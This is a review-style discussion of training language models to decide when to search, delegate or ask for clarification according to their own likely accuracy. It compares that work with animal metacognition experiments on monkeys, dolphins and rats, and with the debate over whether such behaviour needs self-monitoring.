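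MASH gives the model an incentive to search only when it doesn't know the answer, and the trained model does search less often on questions it is more likely to get right without searching. On Natural Questions, the strict model searched on 85% of the questions the untrained model never got right, 51% of those it got right half the time and 19% of those it always got right. The best policy would always search below some level of accuracy and never search above it, but this model's search rate fell gradually as accuracy rose.

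A rule based on question types, such as searching whenever a name is obscure, could produce a similar slope. The model was also instructed to reason before deciding whether to search, so it could have based the decision on a half-remembered answer in its written reasoning, which an outside reader could also see.

Transfer to unfamiliar questions is a better test, and Gul and colleagues' results on it conflict. A model trained on HotpotQA remained selective on Natural Questions, searching on 80% of the never-right questions and 28% of the always-right ones. A model trained on 2Wiki searched on 40% of each group. This second model had seemed selective on 2Wiki itself, where it was right on 32.5% of the questions it answered from memory, while a model trained without search got 9% right overall.

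The two models started with the same knowledge and trained under the same strict penalty, so if the penalty reliably taught a model to consult its memory, both should have distinguished known from unknown facts on Natural Questions. Gul and colleagues suspect that the 2Wiki model learned shortcuts specific to that highly synthetic dataset. They had already removed some question types whose answer was usually "no", because a model could have exploited that pattern.

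The mix of questions in 2Wiki may also explain the failure. The untrained model got 77% of them wrong on every attempt and fewer than 1% right on every attempt, so training gave it few chances to learn when its memory was reliable. Even so, the model earned its reward on 2Wiki by choosing when to search in a way that carried no information about its knowledge of Natural Questions. The HotpotQA model may have learned to assess its memory, or it may have learned cues, such as how well known a name is, that happen to work on both datasets.

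## Letting a model hand over a task or ask for help

A model deciding whether to search has to weigh what it remembers against how useful a search would be, so its choice is only partial evidence of what it knows. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, removed the second consideration. Their models read a question and choose, before attempting it, whether to solve it themselves or delegate it to a more powerful model. The reward is +1 if the choice matches a label made in advance and −1 if it doesn't.

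### Rewarding the judgement itself

The label comes from the model's own results on five attempts at each question before training. For open-ended mathematics problems, one right answer was enough for the label "solve". Science questions required at least three, because they had about ten options each and the model could guess correctly.

During training, neither the model nor a stronger one answers the question. A needless delegation lowers the reward as much as an overconfident attempt. There is no separate penalty for delegating, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the stronger model would have succeeded. The reward therefore depends only on how well the model predicts its own success, whereas a search penalty rewards that prediction only through its effect on answers and search penalties.

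What the model learns to predict depends on how the researchers define success. If one attempt at a mathematics problem succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of five succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^5. This is above one half when *p* is above about 0.13, so the reward favours "solve" even for some problems the model usually gets wrong. A problem it solves one time in five gets the label "solve" about 67% of the time. Under the stricter science rule, it would get that label only about 6% of the time. Someone who will see only one answer needs to know whether a single attempt is likely to succeed, which the mathematics label doesn't measure.

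GRPO had few reward differences to learn from at first, because untrained Qwen3 models chose to solve almost every question, so in most groups all 16 responses earned the same reward. Yang and colleagues therefore trained first on questions where the untrained model sometimes made each choice. For the 4-billion-parameter model, only 183 of 2,260 mathematics questions qualified. Without this stage, the 8-billion-parameter model still chose to solve 484 of 490 test questions.

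### When training changes the ability being judged

The same network solves questions and judges whether it can solve them, so training its judgement can also change its ability. A model might learn to predict its original results perfectly but become worse at mathematics, and its predictions would then be wrong. Yang and colleagues trained on the original labels, but had each trained model attempt the test questions again and scored its choices against the new results.

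This precaution mattered most for models trained by imitation to write only the label. Qwen3-1.7B kept 10.5% of its original accuracy on mathematics after such training. On science, Qwen3-4B's choices matched the old labels more often as training went on, but matched the new ones less often. The model had learned which questions its earlier version could solve, and its choices didn't adjust as its ability declined.

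In a more careful comparison, the imitation methods trained the model on explanations written by a larger model, each followed by the label. Some also included measures to protect the model's problem-solving ability. For each method, the table gives macro F1 and the percentage of the model's original problem-solving accuracy that remained. Macro F1 is a score from 0 to 1. For each of the two choices, it combines how often the model is right when it makes that choice with the share of questions calling for that choice that the model finds. It gives the two choices equal weight.

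| Method | Mathematics, 1.7B | Mathematics, 4B | Science, 1.7B | Science, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.53 / 100 | 0.51 / 100 | 0.46 / 100 | 0.42 / 100 |
| Imitation | 0.64 / 72 | 0.67 / 97 | 0.58 / 85 | 0.60 / 89 |
| Imitation, training only a small added module | 0.73 / 99 | 0.62 / 100 | 0.51 / 100 | 0.54 / 100 |
| Imitation mixed with practice at solving | 0.63 / 95 | 0.75 / 100 | 0.55 / 82 | 0.61 / 96 |
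| Classifier reading the question only | 0.70 / 100 | 0.71 / 100 | 0.55 / 100 | 0.56 / 100 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.84 / 100 | 0.85 / 103 | 0.66 / 101 | 0.67 / 102 |

Reinforcement learning gave the best judgement in all four cases without reducing problem-solving ability. Its advantage was less consistent in the paper's main runs, which covered more models. On science, Qwen3-14B scored 0.57 after reinforcement learning and 0.61 after imitating its own explanations, although imitation also reduced its accuracy by 7.5%.

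Individual questions rarely changed status either. Across eight tests on mathematics and programming, 4.5% of the labels differed before and after reinforcement learning. Repeating the five attempts with an unchanged model would change about 5.4%. This stability is useful in practice, but because the original labels stayed correct throughout training, the experiment can't show whether the model's judgement would follow a change in its ability. Researchers could test this by teaching the trained model to solve a new kind of problem, without giving it more practice at judging, and checking whether it stops delegating those problems.

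### What the trained judgement draws on

The models could have made many of their correct choices on mathematics by recognising the type of problem. The test combined school problems, harder competition-style problems and problems from the AIME, a difficult American competition. Yang and colleagues shuffled each model's choices within each of these three sources, which kept the number of delegations per source but removed any link to individual problems. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.80 to 0.70. Random choices that ignored the source scored 0.47, so about 70% of the model's improvement over chance came from delegating more often on the harder sources. The rest required telling apart problems from the same source, which all six models tested could do to some extent.

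The classifier in the table, which predicts the label from the untrained model's internal representation of the question, did clearly worse than reinforcement learning. On mathematics, most of this gap doesn't depend on the analysis that the trained model writes before choosing, where it could have started to work on the problem (about 150 tokens for Qwen3-4B). When Yang and colleagues made Qwen3-1.7B give its choice first, its mathematics score stayed at 0.80, though on science the scores fell by four or five points.

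The classifier's weaker performance is still poor evidence of privileged access. The classifier was much smaller than the full network, so it may just have been worse at recognising hard questions. A fairer comparison would use a different language model of similar size, trained by reinforcement learning on the same labels. Yang and colleagues didn't make that comparison.

The researchers tested answer consistency by sampling five answers from the untrained Qwen3-4B and using the agreement among them to decide. This method scored 0.78 on mathematics, just below the trained model's 0.80 in the main runs, and 0.75 on science, where the trained model scored 0.64. Sampling five full solutions takes far more computation than writing a short judgement, but the science result shows that the model's own answers contained information its trained judgement missed.

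Transfer to unfamiliar questions was uneven. After training on mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.63 on science, up from 0.46 before training. Qwen3-4B scored 0.51, about the same as random choices. Both did better on 722 Python programming problems. The mathematics-trained Qwen3-1.7B solved 67% of the problems it chose to solve and 15% of those it chose to delegate, although it had not been trained to judge code.

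Programming problems also provided the most direct test of whether the judgement is specific to the model. Yang and colleagues measured how often each Qwen model and OLMoE, a model from another laboratory, solved each problem in 32 attempts. If the trained models had learned only general difficulty, their choices should follow OLMoE's success about as well as their own. Instead, each Qwen model's choices correlated more strongly with its own success rate (0.22 to 0.32, with OLMoE's held constant) than with OLMoE's (0.04 to 0.09, with its own held constant).

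This is better evidence of self-assessment than success on familiar questions, because the models weren't trained on labels showing which programming problems they could solve. But OLMoE's success rate alone is an imperfect measure of how hard a problem is for models in general. Some features of a problem may make it hard for most models but not for OLMoE, and a Qwen model that detected those features would appear to be assessing itself. Comparisons with several other models of similar strength would make that explanation less likely.

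### When help is worth its price

Outside this kind of training, asking has consequences. Suppose a right answer is worth *V* points, asking costs *c*, and the model will use whatever answer the helper gives. The model should ask when

*V* × (helper's chance of success − model's chance of success) > *c*

If success earns *V* = 1 point and asking for help carries a penalty of 0.2, a model with a 60% chance of success should ask a helper with a 95% chance, because the gain of 0.35 exceeds the penalty. If the model has a 5% chance and the helper 15%, the gain is 0.10 and the model should answer alone. A model that follows the rule perfectly will hand over the question it is more likely to get right and keep the one it will almost certainly get wrong. If success earns 10 points instead, the gains are 3.5 and 1, and the model should ask for help with both questions.

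In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) use a special case in which the helper is a person who is always right. If an error is four times as bad as asking for help, acting alone has an expected loss of 4 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's probability of being right, and asking has a loss of 1. The model should therefore act alone only when *p* is above 75%.

Yang and colleagues extended their main experiment with a reward that penalized delegation. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, could answer a science question itself or pass it to Qwen3-32B. Answering earned the small model's measured success rate on the question, and delegating earned the larger model's success rate minus a fixed penalty. The small model failed 49.1% of the time, which included 29.9 percentage points where the larger model succeeded and 19.2 where both failed. Delegating based only on the small model's chance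 of failure would waste calls on the questions that both failed. With the same number of calls, models trained on this reward used the larger model better than the untrained alternatives did. At higher penalties, though, the trained models stopped delegating entirely, partly because too few groups of responses contained both answering and delegating.

The penalty for using help can also discourage requests that succeed. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a right answer reached with heavily penalised help gets a negative advantage if its reward is below the group's average. Suppose two responses succeed alone and earn 1, one succeeds with help and earns 0.5 after the penalty, and one fails alone and earns 0. The average is 0.625, so training makes the response that asked for help less likely. That is correct if the model succeeds alone two times in three, but three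 unaided attempts are weak evidence that it does.

*Learning to Ask* (Kim, Li and Lee, 2026) combines the two approaches. Before training, small models often called a stronger adviser less on harder problems than on easier ones. The researchers first rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for calling the adviser on problems it had solved in at most 12 of 16 attempts, and for not calling it on the others. They rewarded right answers only in a later stage, and gave that reward little weight in training the decision to call, because a reward for correctness alone can encourage needless calls. The first stage trains self-assessment much as Yang and colleagues did, and the later one trains the model to use the advice.

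### Asking for help at a certain loss

Models that haven't had such training may completely ignore the points they lose by asking for help. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions. Each model could pick one of four answers or consult an expert. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, whoever gave it. The prompt stated the expert's accuracy, a fixed deduction for consulting the expert and a further deduction for waiting. The researchers tested 54 combinations of the three.

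They measured each model's confidence separately and adjusted it to match the model's accuracy. They then compared the model's choices with a simple rule that a model should ask the expert when its confidence is below the expert's accuracy minus the fee and the waiting cost. If the expert is 80% accurate and the fee and waiting cost are each 0.1, the model should ask when its confidence is below 60%.

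At the highest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, a model can decide not to ask without estimating its confidence, because even a right answer from the expert scores at most −0.5, while a wrong answer given alone scores 0. The models still asked on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. Introducing a waiting penalty of 0.1 increased asking by 12 to 14 percentage points in four of them. When asking carried no penalty, raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 to a rise of 5.6.

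Arithmetic was part of the difficulty. In a separate task with no questions to answer, all seven models picked the larger of two numbers almost perfectly. But when given the accuracies and the cost, they chose the better action on only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials. Supplying both expected scores raised this to between 83.4% and 99.7%. The researchers had also turned off the models' extended reasoning and read the decision from the first token. In a different task, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that reasoning helped when the prompt also stated the costs, raising Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct decisions from 62.0% to 78.8%. Wording also had an effect, as five of the seven models asked more often when the prompt merely added that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, with no points at stake.

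All seven models asked for help more often when their confidence was lower, even after the researchers adjusted for the 54 combinations of accuracy and cost, so these failures don't show that the models lacked self-knowledge. With no waiting cost, they asked on 38% to 98% of the questions in their least confident tenth and on 0% to 52% of those in their most confident tenth. Under the same terms, which questions a model asked for help on was therefore related to its confidence, but its overall rate of asking depended heavily on something other than confidence.

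DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found the same separation by telling eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and recording when they handed the decision to a person. GPT-5-mini handed over half its decisions when the stated accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%. These thresholds were largely unrelated to the models' estimates of their own accuracy. A model that often asks for help may be unsure of itself or may just have a high threshold for acting alone.

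A good score can be equally misleading. In another task, You and colleagues let eight models either answer trivia questions themselves or consult Qwen3-32B. They then had a program make that choice by the simple rule, using stored answers from the models and the expert. The program earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models' own choices. When it used each model's average accuracy instead of its confidence on each question, the gain was just as large, at 0.185 to 0.276. Nearly all the benefit came from accounting for the points lost by consulting the expert, which doesn't require knowing which questions the model will get wrong.

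Training can teach a model to account for costs when deciding whether to ask for help, without teaching it to judge its own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the stated accuracy from the prompt, calculate the expected cost of an error and compare it with the cost of asking. The model then made the right decision almost every time, including on a type of task it hadn't trained on. When the prompt didn't state the accuracy, the model made up a figure, and about 84% of its decisions were right.

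### Questions about what the user wants

A model may also ask for help because the request is unclear. Suppose a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, a tax figure, and the table lists one amount for 2018 and another for 2019. Even a model that can read the table perfectly doesn't know which year the user means. Handing the task to a stronger model wouldn't help, but the user could easily name the year.

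The value of asking here depends on the possible meanings and on what happens after a mistake. If the two years are equally likely, a right answer is worth 1 and asking a question subtracts 0.2, then asking earns 0.8 and guessing earns 0.5. But if the user can correct a wrong guess with the same 0.2 deduction, guessing first earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. The model's chance of solving the task once the request is clear can be the same in both cases. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that estimates such values before deciding whether to ask. Its estimates often showed no advantage to asking when mistakes were easy to correct.

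Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained models to ask clarifying questions with a method called CIGAsk. It rewards a good final answer, adds 0.3 if the model asks about a request labelled ambiguous, and subtracts 0.3 if the model fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one. A further reward measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the right answer. On questions about financial tables, the trained Qwen2.5-7B asked about 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. After imitation training alone, it had never asked about either.

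The ambiguity label is the same for every model, so a model can earn the bonus by reading carefully, as with the unsolvable problems that Shi and colleagues used. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, by contrast, two models with different abilities get different labels for the same question. But noticing ambiguity can also depend on what a model knows. If two films share a title, a model that has heard of only one won't notice that a question about them is ambiguous. CIGAsk would give that model the same penalty for not asking as a model that knew both films and overlooked the ambiguity.

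*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for writing its reasoning and clarifying question in the required format, and for the question's quality as rated by a language model. The share of booking and similar tasks the model completed in conversation rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, so learning to ask good questions clearly helped. But the rating covers qualities such as relevance and clarity, and neither part of the reward depends on whether the model completes the task or could have completed it without asking.

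## Animals rewarded for declining hard trials

Psychologists were rewarding animals for declining the right trials long before anyone trained a language model to abstain. In these experiments, an animal earns food for right answers, loses time for wrong ones and may skip a trial. It does best by skipping the trials it would probably get wrong, as a model does under the +1, 0, −1 reward. Some animals learn to do this, but researchers still disagree about whether they monitor their own uncertainty or respond to something simpler.

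### A dolphin, some monkeys and a third option

*Animal Metacognition* (Smith, Beran and colleagues, 2009) reviews the early experiments, beginning with one from 1995 on a bottlenosed dolphin. One response was correct for a tone of 2,100 Hz and another for any lower tone, down to 1,200 Hz. A third response let the dolphin decline the trial and get an easier one. The dolphin used it most for tones about 14 Hz below 2,100 Hz, close to the smallest difference it could detect. It swam quickly to the response paddles on easy trials but slowed down and wavered on hard ones.

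In later experiments with rhesus monkeys, declining a trial brought no reward and simply moved the monkey on to the next one. *Formal models in animal-metacognition research* (Smith, Zakrzewski and Church, 2015) describes a monkey that judged whether a box of scattered white dots was sparse or dense. The boxes had 60 levels of density, with the boundary between levels 30 and 31. A right answer earned food, and a wrong one led to a timeout during which the monkey could earn nothing. Over about 3,000 trials, the monkey declined mostly near the boundary, where errors were most likely. People often behave the same way on such tasks and say they declined because they felt unsure.

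Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, tested memory instead of perception. A monkey studied an image, waited, and then chose whether to take a memory test that it hadn't yet seen. If it took the test, it got a peanut for picking the studied image from among several and nothing for picking wrongly. If it declined, it always got a food pellet, which monkeys like less than peanuts. On some trials, the monkey had to take the test.

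The forced tests show whether the monkey declines the right trials. Suppose it remembers the image half the time and otherwise guesses, with one chance in four of being right. It will then get 62.5% of the forced tests right. If it declines at random, it will do equally well on the chosen tests, but if it declines whenever it has forgotten, it will get them all right. In *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, Crystal (2019) recounts that Hampton's monkeys declined more often after longer delays and were more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones, especially when the delay was long. A rule such as "decline after long delays" can't explain this difference, because at any one delay it would leave the two accuracies equal.

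### How reward could teach an animal to decline

An animal might decline hard trials because of what has followed them in the past. Smith and colleagues list three ways this could happen. Stimuli near the boundary lead to errors and timeouts, so the animal may come to avoid them. Feedback after every trial lets it connect each timeout to a particular stimulus. And many experimenters reward declining with food, which makes that response attractive in itself.

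Foote and Crystal's experiment on rats had all three features. The rats classified noises as short or long, and earned six pellets for a right answer, none for a wrong one and three for declining. Answering therefore earned more on average when the chance of being right was above 50%, the same threshold as in *TruthRL*. The rats declined more often when the noise was of intermediate length, and their accuracy fell most on hard trials they couldn't decline. But a rat could have approached the best policy by learning how many pellets each length of noise usually brought.

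Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, turned this idea into a reinforcement-learning model. For each combination of stimulus and response, the model stores a value that comes to reflect past rewards over many trials. For example, if food counts as 1, a timeout as −2 and declining as 0, the value of answering a stimulus the model gets right 90% of the time settles at about 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. For a stimulus it gets right 60% of the time, the value settles at 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the model learns to decline, even though nothing in it represents uncertainty. According to Crystal, models of this type reproduce the main results from the rats, Hampton's monkeys and several other experiments.

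Smith, Beran and colleagues published an even simpler model in 2008 that shows how the difference between chosen and forced tests could arise. The tendency to answer "sparse" is strongest for the sparsest boxes and weakens towards the middle of the range. The tendency to answer "dense" is strongest for the densest boxes and also weakens towards the middle. The tendency to decline is weak but constant. The strongest tendency on a trial determines the response.

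Perception is noisy, so the same box sometimes looks clearly sparse and sometimes looks intermediate. When it looks clearly sparse, the animal answers and is usually right. When it looks intermediate, neither answer is strongly favored and the animal declines. If the experimenter forces it to answer on those trials too, its accuracy falls. The same explanation applies to memory tests, with the strength of a fading memory in place of apparent density.

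In this model, the animal's decision depends on its own impression or memory as well as on what the screen shows, so an observer who saw only the screen couldn't fully predict it. The animal declines when its memory is too weak to produce a response stronger than the tendency to decline, but no separate process registers that the memory is weak.

A model can fit an animal's choices well without describing how the animal makes them. Smith, Zakrzewski and Church fitted the constant-tendency model to their monkey's choices and compared it with a rival in which the monkey monitors its uncertainty and declines trials that fall between two confidence limits. The first model's predictions were off by 1.9 percentage points on average and the second's by 1.4. The second could also reproduce the first's predictions to within 0.13 points, so no amount of data from this task could separate them. Crystal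 answers that such models only need to show that the behaviour can arise without metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Both points seem right. The models' success is not evidence that monkeys learn by simple association, but because simple association can produce the behaviour, declining hard trials is weak evidence that monkeys do anything more.

### Carruthers's objection

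The philosopher Peter Carruthers made a different objection in 2008, which grants that monkeys think about their choices. He argued that differences in the strength of their beliefs and desires are enough to explain the behaviour. A monkey looking at a box of intermediate density has a weak belief that it is sparse and a similarly weak belief that it is dense. It therefore expects little food and a likely timeout from either answer, and it declines because it wants to avoid the timeout. These beliefs and desires are first-order states, because they are about the box, the food and the timeout rather than the monkey's own mind.

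In a later version, Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, describe declining as a response to risk. They distinguish controlling a mental process from representing it. Attention controls perception, for example, but nobody considers attention a form of metacognition. They also think people's reports of having felt unsure prove little, because people can work out afterwards that they must have been uncertain, even if awareness of uncertainty played no part in the decision.

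Carruthers also proposed a mechanism that holds an animal back when two competing plans are almost equally strong, and prompts it to look for more information. Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2009), in *Metacognition is prior*, reply that a mechanism that assesses the output of other mental processes is already metacognitive. Part of this disagreement is about definitions. An animal with Carruthers's mechanism monitors itself in the sense that it registers and uses its current state, but Carruthers thinks metacognition also requires representing the plans themselves. If differences in the strength of belief alone can explain the animal's behaviour, it doesn't need even the simpler kind of self-monitoring.

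Experiments with capuchin monkeys tested the risk account. The monkeys easily learned a "middle" response for boxes of intermediate density, but hardly ever used a decline response for the same boxes. Smith and colleagues report that five of six still ignored the decline response when each error led to a 90-second timeout, long enough for about 30 trials. They argue that because capuchins are good at simple associative learning, declining must require something else.

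Carruthers and a colleague suggested instead that capuchins tolerate risk. When researchers later increased the choices from two to six, which cut the success rate of guessing from 50% to below 20%, the capuchins began to decline hard trials. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) note in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* that the animals still did so fairly rarely. The result supports the view that an animal's attitude to risk affects how often it declines. Language models similarly differ in how readily they ask for help. The result doesn't show what signal the animal uses to recognize that a particular trial is risky.

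### Delayed and pooled feedback

If animals learn to decline by linking timeouts to particular stimuli, they should fail to learn when they can't tell which stimuli led to timeouts. In a 2006 experiment described by Smith and colleagues, monkeys judged a whole block of boxes before getting any feedback. They then received all the food they had earned, followed by all the timeouts. One of the two monkeys still declined selectively.

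The boxes had 26 levels of density, and "sparse" was correct up to level 13, but this monkey switched to answering "dense" at around level 9. It was right on 95% of the level 6 boxes it attempted and only 24% of those at level 13. Yet it declined the two levels equally often, because whether it declined depended on how far a box was from its own switching point. If it had been avoiding the boxes that were rewarded least often, it should have declined level 13 far more often than level 6.

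That is good evidence that the monkey did not decide by tallying past rewards. The monkey was not especially likely to decline boxes that it consistently misjudged, which shows a limit on what it could detect. A language model that relied on answer consistency would also fail to detect errors it made consistently.

However, Crystal points out that the constant-tendency model can also explain the results with pooled feedback. If the monkey's two answering tendencies both weakened towards level 9, its pattern of declining would be symmetrical around that level, whatever the correct boundary was. The monkey could have acquired those tendencies at the start of each new task, when it briefly received immediate feedback on the sparsest and densest boxes.

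In a follow-up, Couchman and colleagues moved monkeys from judging density to judging the length of lines or the flatness of ellipses, again without feedback on each trial. The monkeys still declined the hardest trials. Values attached to particular boxes wouldn't help them judge lines, so this result seems to be stronger evidence against learned avoidance. Yet Le Pelley set out to explain this result, among others, and Crystal accepts that Le Pelley's model reproduces it.

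### Choices made before the test

When the decline option appears alongside the possible answers, an animal may decline just because no answer attracts it strongly. Subias and colleagues call this response competition. Hampton's monkeys chose whether to decline before the answers appeared, so neither response competition nor any visible difficulty in the test could have guided them.

Some animals find it harder to decline a memory test before they see it. In experiments where orangutans and gorillas could take one grape for certain or search for two under a cup, most took the certain grape more often when they lacked information. But when they had to decide before the memory test, only one animal in each experiment declined appropriately. Seeing the test can also give an animal information it didn't have earlier. In *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory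 by rhesus monkeys* (2025), six monkeys judged their memory accurately both during the delay and once the test was in view. On a task that favoured a sense of familiarity, they were most accurate with the test in view.

Even when an animal chooses in advance, a weak memory could affect the choice directly. Crystal argues that a fading memory competing with a constant tendency to decline would reproduce Hampton's results, including those from delays new to the monkeys and from trials with no image to remember.

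Experiments that interfere directly with the brain give further evidence. Subias and colleagues describe a monkey that still declined appropriately when magnetic stimulation disrupted its memory, although nothing on the screen indicated which memories had been affected. In other experiments, disrupting part of the prefrontal cortex made monkeys' confidence judgements worse without making their answers worse. This is hard to explain if monkeys decline simply because an answer is weak, but it fits a separate process that assesses answers. Carruthers could reply that the disruption affected the monkeys' assessment of risk, which is also separate from memory and perception but is still about the world.

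### Bets on a new task

Kornell, Son and Terrace (2006), in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, tested whether monkeys could transfer confidence judgements from one task to another. The monkeys first learned to bet on their own answers in perceptual tasks. They then did a memory task in which they saw six pictures in sequence and had to find one of them in a set of nine. After touching a picture but before learning whether it was right, they chose between two icons. If they chose the first, they gained three tokens for a right answer and lost three for a wrong one. If they chose the second, they gained one token either way. They could exchange the tokens for food.

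The risky bet gains 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 3 tokens on average, where *p* is the chance that the answer is right. This average is more than 1 token when *p* is above two-thirds. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after right answers than after wrong ones, and did so immediately on the new task.

The monkeys in Kornell and colleagues' study are unlikely to have learned which stimuli to bet on, because their training involved perception and the new task involved memory. The bet also came after the answer, so the two didn't compete. The monkeys might still have relied on a cue that both tasks provide, such as how long they hesitated, which an outside observer could use equally well. Later work described by Subias and colleagues found that monkeys didn't normally use their reaction times this way, and began to do so only when researchers disrupted the prefrontal cortex. The transfer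 to memory doesn't affect Carruthers's account, because a weak belief about any kind of picture could make a bet on it seem risky.

### Where the dispute stands

Subias and colleagues report a consensus that simple associative learning can't fully explain the behaviour of primates in these experiments, and that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own mental processes. The evidence for capuchins remains mixed. Hampton (2019) reached a similar view, calling monkeys "sometimes metacognitive". Crystal objects that declaring a consensus doesn't resolve the problem. He wants a model of metacognition precise enough to make predictions that the simpler models don't.

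Carruthers and Williams accept that monkeys make flexible, controlled decisions, and they don't rely on associative learning. Their disagreement with the consensus rests on a distinction Subias and colleagues describe between being in a state and knowing that one is in it. A monkey can be uncertain, and act sensibly because of it, without representing itself as uncertain. Experiments that let animals decline trials are much better at showing whether an animal's choices depend on its own state than whether it represents that state.

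### Three tests

The dispute has produced three tests that apply to any subject trained by reward, including a language model.

One approach is to use novel material and give no feedback on it. A subject that has only learned to avoid particular stimuli should then no longer be able to pick the right trials to decline. But the new material has to differ in more than appearance. A monkey that moves from dots to lines could succeed by declining stimuli in the middle of the range, which are hard in both tasks. Moving from perception to memory, as Kornell and colleagues did, rules out that strategy.

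Experiments should also make the subject choose whether to take or decline a test before seeing it, so that it can't respond to visible signs of difficulty or decline only because no answer stands out. The evidence is more convincing if the material stays the same while the subject's knowledge changes, as when a monkey remembers an image on one trial and has forgotten it on another.

The remaining test is to change how the subject responds. A subject that has learned to decline trials might have to bet, ask for a hint or state its confidence instead, without having practiced this on the same material. If training has only strengthened one response in certain circumstances, the subject should have to learn the new response from scratch. Kornell's monkeys didn't face this test with their bets, because the task changed but the two icons they used to bet stayed the same.

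Carruthers and Williams describe an experiment in which Nicholson and colleagues gave adults a task modelled on the monkeys' decline task, and separately asked them to state their confidence on the same sort of material. The correlation between performance on the two tasks was almost zero. Autistic participants did as well as the others at declining but worse at stating their confidence. Carruthers and Williams conclude that the decline task probably doesn't measure metacognition, although they acknowledge that people might have two separate forms of it.

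## What trained confidence tracks

Yax and colleagues trained ten open language models to predict their own accuracy. To find out what the models had learned, they too tested the predictions on topics absent from the training data. Because a prediction can correlate with accuracy and still depend on something else, they also compared the predictions with answer consistency, or how concentrated a model's answers to a question are.

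### Ten models trained to predict their accuracy

The models, most of which had 3 to 9 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. They chose an option without written reasoning, so success depended mainly on what they knew. Each topic was used only for training or only for testing. The medical test topics, for example, were ophthalmology, physiology and skin. The arithmetic test set was much closer to its training set. The models were tested on multiplication by one-digit numbers after training on addition, subtraction and multiplication by larger numbers.

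A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the correct option. The model's consistency is 0 if it gives every option the same probability and 1 if it always picks the same option. The table shows both for a question with four options.

| Probability of the right option | Probabilities of the wrong options | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
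| 70% | 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| 25% | 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10% | 70%, 10%, 10% | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |

In the last row, the model reliably picks the same wrong option. Suppose the question is 48,213 × 87, and the options include the right answer, 4,194,531, and a wrong one, 4,194,831. If the model picks the wrong one 97% of the time, it should predict an accuracy close to zero, but a prediction based on how consistently it answers would be high.

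During training, the model read a multiple-choice question and an instruction to estimate, before answering, its chance of being right. A linear probe converted a weighted sum of the model's final-layer activations into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusted the probe and a small set of added weights to reduce the squared difference between this number and the original model's accuracy.

Before training, the models wrote their confidence as a percentage, and its correlation with accuracy on the test topics averaged 0.04. After training, confidence came from a probe instead, and the average was 0.73, with a rise for every model and dataset. Some of the gain may come from the switch to a probe. An untrained probe couldn't serve as a baseline because it gives arbitrary numbers.

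### Accuracy on familiar questions, consistency on others

On the medical test questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Plotted against accuracy, its confidence formed a U, with high values where the model was nearly always right, lower values in the middle, and high values again where it kept choosing the same wrong option. Confidence never fell below 25%, the success rate of a blind guess, although accuracy on many questions did.

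The result was reversed on arithmetic, where the same model's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Averaged over the ten models, the correlation with accuracy was higher than the correlation with consistency by 0.27 on arithmetic, and lower by 0.12 on the academic and medical questions.

When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency on arithmetic questions, but followed consistency more closely on the other subjects. This isn't simply because arithmetic is easier to judge, since the confidence of models trained on academic or medical questions followed consistency more closely on arithmetic too. Yax and colleagues conclude that confidence tracks accuracy only near the training data.

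They checked this by measuring how similar each test question was to its 100 nearest training questions. On questions less similar to the training questions, the model's confidence was closer to consistency and further from accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49. However, 24,000 of the 38,581 test questions were arithmetic, so some of this correlation may reflect a difference between arithmetic and other subjects rather than an effect of distance.

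Confidence also began to track consistency before it tracked accuracy. The correlation between confidence and consistency peaked early in training and then stayed steady. On the academic and medical datasets, confidence later matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but this never extended to the test topics. The models had apparently learned how often they answered particular questions, and closely related ones, correctly.

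The squared-error loss explains why a model would use consistency on unfamiliar questions. Suppose it gives 97% to a single option on each of 100 questions, and that option is right on 80 of them. Its average accuracy is

0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.01 ≈ 0.78

If the model can't distinguish the 20 errors from the other answers, it minimises its loss by predicting 78% for all 100 questions. This confidence is well calibrated overall but far too high for each of the 20 errors. A system that withheld answers with less than 50% confidence would still show all 20 errors.

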